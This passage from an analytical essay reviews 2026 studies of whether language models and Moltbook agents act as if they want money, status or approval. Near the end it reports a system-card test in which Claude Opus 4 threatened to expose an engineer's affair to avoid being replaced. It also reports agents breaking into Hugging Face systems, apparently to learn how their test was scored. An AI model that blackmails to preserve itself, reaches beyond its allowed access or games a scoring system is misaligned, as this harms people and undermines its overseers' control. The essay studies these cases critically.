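| GPT-4o Mini | 83.7% | 75.6% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.9% | 62.5% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 78.6% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 50.4% | 21.0% |
| Average | 81.1% | 62.1% | 12.5% |

The promise of money also raised the models' reported motivation. We would conclude that a person who behaved like this wanted the money, but the models had no use for a thousand dollars. The researchers also stopped each answer as soon as the model announced its choice, so it never did the work or found out whether anyone would pay.

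In another part of the study, models did carry out tasks, and promising them money had mixed effects on their effort and the quality of their work. Threatening them with a loss of money worked better than promising a gain for every model except Llama. This pattern resembles the human tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain. Discouraging the models reliably made their work worse.

Imitation could explain most of this, because in the text that models learn from, people become keener when offered a thousand dollars and give up when told that their efforts are pointless. Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 people how motivated a typical human, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. For one task, volunteering at an animal shelter, participants thought that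 a person would be keen and an AI would not, but the models reported high motivation.

Alternatively, the models may have taken the promise as information about the user. Someone who offers $1,000 for one task and nothing for the other evidently cares more about the first, and training teaches models to do what users want. Researchers could test this by promising the money to a stranger instead. If the models picked that task just as often, a desire to own money would not be the reason.

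Models' stated motivation correlated with the quality of their work, as judged by GPT-4o, at between 0.33 and 0.41. This is weaker evidence that motivation affects performance than it looks, because the list of tasks included 169 physical tasks that no chatbot could do and 70 that it ought to refuse. A model would probably report low motivation for these and do them badly even if motivation had no effect on its work.

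A version of the extinction test would be more informative, but a model that remembers nothing between sessions can't learn from experience that the money never comes. The experimenters would have to tell it about earlier broken promises or keep it in one long session.

### Senior and junior copies

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Barkett (2026) adapted a 1972 experiment on rank. In the original, American airmen judged whether patterns of rectangles contained more black or more white. They changed their minds more often if they believed their partner was an officer. Barkett replaced the airmen with pairs of language models. Both models in a pair read the same film review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each model then learned its partner's credentials and rating, and could change its own rating.

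The main comparison paired two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Barkett described one as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee. He counted a copy as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. He also paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Pair | First model defers | Second model defers |
|---|---|---|
| Senior GPT-4.1-nano and junior GPT-4.1-nano | 24.1% | 59.2% |
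| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-nano, equal standing | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Senior GPT-4.1-nano and junior GPT-3.5-turbo | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, equal standing | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Junior GPT-4.1-nano and senior GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Between identical copies, the titles clearly mattered. They lowered the senior copy's rate of deference by about 18 percentage points and raised the junior's by about 15, compared with copies of equal standing. (Barkett describes 50 trials per condition in his methods but reports about 500 in his results. With 50 the difference between senior and junior would still be large.)

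Barkett concludes that differences in ability matter more than titles, because GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in about three-quarters of trials whatever its title. But GPT-4.1-nano, supposedly the more capable model, deferred about as often when the two had equal standing. If ability were the reason, it should have deferred less than GPT-3.5-turbo. A simpler explanation may be that two copies of one model often start with the same rating, so neither can defer by moving towards the other. Two different models probably disagree more often, which gives both more chances to defer.

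The experiment measures deference, which is not the same as a desire for status. A model that cared only about accuracy would also listen to an expert. Suppose the junior's ratings have a typical error of 0.2 and the senior's of 0.1, and that their errors are independent. The most accurate compromise gives the senior's rating a weight of

$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+0.1^2} = 0.8.$$

The junior should therefore move four-fifths of the way towards the senior, and the senior a fifth of the way towards the junior, even if neither has any interest in rank. In the 1972 experiment, military rank had nothing to do with judging rectangles, so the airmen's deference was harder to explain as a search for accuracy. Barkett deliberately gave the senior model expertise in the task itself, so deference to it is easier to explain that way.

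Deference even to an irrelevant title would show only that a model had learned how juniors treat seniors. Barkett warns that models which seek status could deceive people or resist correction, but none of his trials let a model gain or lose rank. A test for status-seeking could let two copies of a model bid for the senior role and require the winner to accept a lower score on the task. A copy that aimed only for a high score would turn the promotion down.

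### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, lets people watch AI agents over a longer period. Only agents can post, comment and vote there. Upvotes raise the score of a post or comment. The closest thing to status on the site is karma, a running total of the approval an agent has received.

Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, interacted little at first. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote about 129,000 posts and comments. No one replied to 93.5 per cent of the comments, and 34.1 per cent of all messages were exact duplicates.

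Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents for a month and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent that had received upvotes, they found the post with the highest score and calculated

$$r = \frac{\text{number of posts after the highest-scoring one}}{\text{total number of posts}}.$$

The researchers took a value above 0.5 to mean that the agent became more active after its greatest success. The average fell steadily from about 0.6 among the agents with the most karma to about 0.35 among those with just over 5 points.

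Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose that votes have no effect, and that an agent's best post is equally likely to come anywhere in its history. An agent with $n$ posts would then have an average $r$ of

$$\frac{n-1}{2n},$$

which is 0.33 for an agent with three posts and 0.495 for one with a hundred. Agents with little karma had probably posted less, so they would have lower values even if none of them ever noticed a vote. Only the figure of 0.6 for the most popular agents seems to need another explanation.

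Changes on the site could explain why an agent posted more after its most successful post. In early February, the site's operators told agents to check in every half hour instead of every few hours. On 9 February alone, agents published more than 350,000 automated posts that created a kind of digital token. An agent whose best post came in the first week might therefore have posted more afterwards for reasons unrelated to that post's success.

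Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, reached a very different conclusion from 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. They found that votes on Moltbook carry almost no information. About 54 per cent of posts and 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes at all. The length of a post had a correlation of only 0.063 with its upvotes, and an agent's karma had one of 0.050 with how active it was. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts. (A few posts with thousands of votes can distort correlations like these, but the number of comments without a single vote doesn't have that problem.)

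Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the agents' behaviour mainly to their instructions. An agent on the site regularly downloads a checklist and carries it out step by step. The researchers used old copies of the instructions to find when they changed, then compared behaviour before and after. On 8 February, the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, and their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, a new checklist included the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48 per cent.

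Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. If the site enforces a limit, an agent's obedience doesn't show what it would do without the limit. The fall in March followed a jump of 160 per cent in late February, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. The researchers also had only four days of data after the change. The new checklist also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with any upvotes then rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent.

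The two studies can still be reconciled. Upvotes could encourage an agent to post more even if they are a poor guide to quality, just as a slot machine keeps people playing by paying out at random. The checklist in the agents' instructions may also determine how often a typical agent posts, while upvotes account for some of the differences between agents.

Another study helps to narrow down what the votes might be doing. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents write more of whatever has been popular. They divided an agent's posts into consecutive groups, for instance of ten, and picked out the top and bottom 30 per cent of each group by score. A computer program represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers, so that they could measure how far apart two sets of posts were. Let $d(A,B)$ be the distance between the average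 meanings of two sets. Their measure was

$$\big[d(\text{next},\text{low})-d(\text{now},\text{low})\big]-\big[d(\text{next},\text{high})-d(\text{now},\text{high})\big].$$

Here "now" is the current group of posts, "next" is the group after it, and "high" and "low" are the most and least popular posts in the current group. The result is positive if the agent moves away from "low" and towards "high".

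Li and colleagues found that the results clustered around zero and looked almost the same when they shuffled the scores at random. If upvotes have any effect, it seems to be on how much an agent posts rather than what it posts about. A person who craved approval would usually post more about the topics that had earned upvotes.

Feng and colleagues did find that, after their highest-scoring post, 71 per cent of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to the personal description on their profile. They suggest that social rewards lead agents away from their stated identities. But agents' activity generally became less like their profiles over the first week, and a burst of automated token posts would make almost any agent look less like its description. Since agents didn't move towards their own popular posts, pursuit of votes doesn't explain the change very well.

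It is unclear whether an agent could learn from the votes it receives. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no lasting memory between visits, whereas Li and colleagues say they have it. Without such memory, an agent could still look up its karma and respond to the number, but it couldn't gradually come to love approval as Mill thought people come to love money.

An experiment could settle whether upvotes make agents post more. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention a study of a human site in which researchers gave randomly chosen contributions a single upvote, which made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely. Researchers could do the same on Moltbook and compare how often agents with and without the added upvote posted afterwards. Because the upvotes would be assigned at random, neither an agent's earlier activity nor a new checklist could explain a difference.

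### Money and fame on Moltbook

Some behaviour on the site looks like a desire for wealth, and we would probably call people greedy if they did the same. The automated token posts made up 57.2 per cent of the posts that Feng and colleagues collected. Holtz found thousands of messages advertising a cryptocurrency named after President Trump, and others asking readers to send money.

But the messages were often identical, which suggests copying or a script rather than many agents separately deciding to get rich. Each agent also has a human owner who may have told it to make money. Feng and colleagues cite research by Ning Li that found people had started many of the site's crazes. In such cases the owner is the one who wants wealth, and the agent is closer to a tool.

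On 14 February the site banned agents from promoting cryptocurrency in its main forum, and the number of such posts there fell by 83 per cent, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues count this as a success for the rule. However, the share of posts about cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. These figures imply that the total number of posts in the forum fell by about 80 per cent, so most of the decline would have happened even if cryptocurrency's share had stayed the same. The agents hardly obeyed the ban, but this does not show that they cared about promoting cryptocurrency, because a script left running would also have ignored it.

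There is less sign of a desire for fame. In 91.4 per cent of threads with comments, the agent that had written the post never commented there itself. A person who posts in the hope of being admired usually comes back to thank the admirers or argue with the critics. Until March the checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies, and authors were no more likely to take part in the first few days after it did. (They may have read the comments without answering, which would leave no trace.)

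Agents on Moltbook also had little chance of becoming famous. Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts. The most influential agents, measured by who replied to whom, also changed from day to day. An agent can't become famous if other agents don't remember it, so the lack of fame-seeking on Moltbook is weak evidence about how the same models would behave in front of a lasting audience.

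### Agents at work

A model working as an agent can gain real control over computers and people, which it can't do by answering questionnaires or earning upvotes. Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 describes a test of such an agent. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

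The blackmail was an attempt to gain social power over the engineer. But the experimenters had left the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement, and the scenario resembled the plot of a thriller. The model may have been continuing the story, or using control over the engineer as a means to stay in service. Neither explanation requires it to enjoy having power over him. Researchers could test this by letting the model learn partway through that the company had cancelled the replacement. If it had wanted only to stay in service, it would then have no reason to keep threatening him.

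The research organisation METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored. If so, access to other people's computers was a means to that end. A liking for control would have been visible only if the agents had kept breaking in after they knew how the scoring worked.
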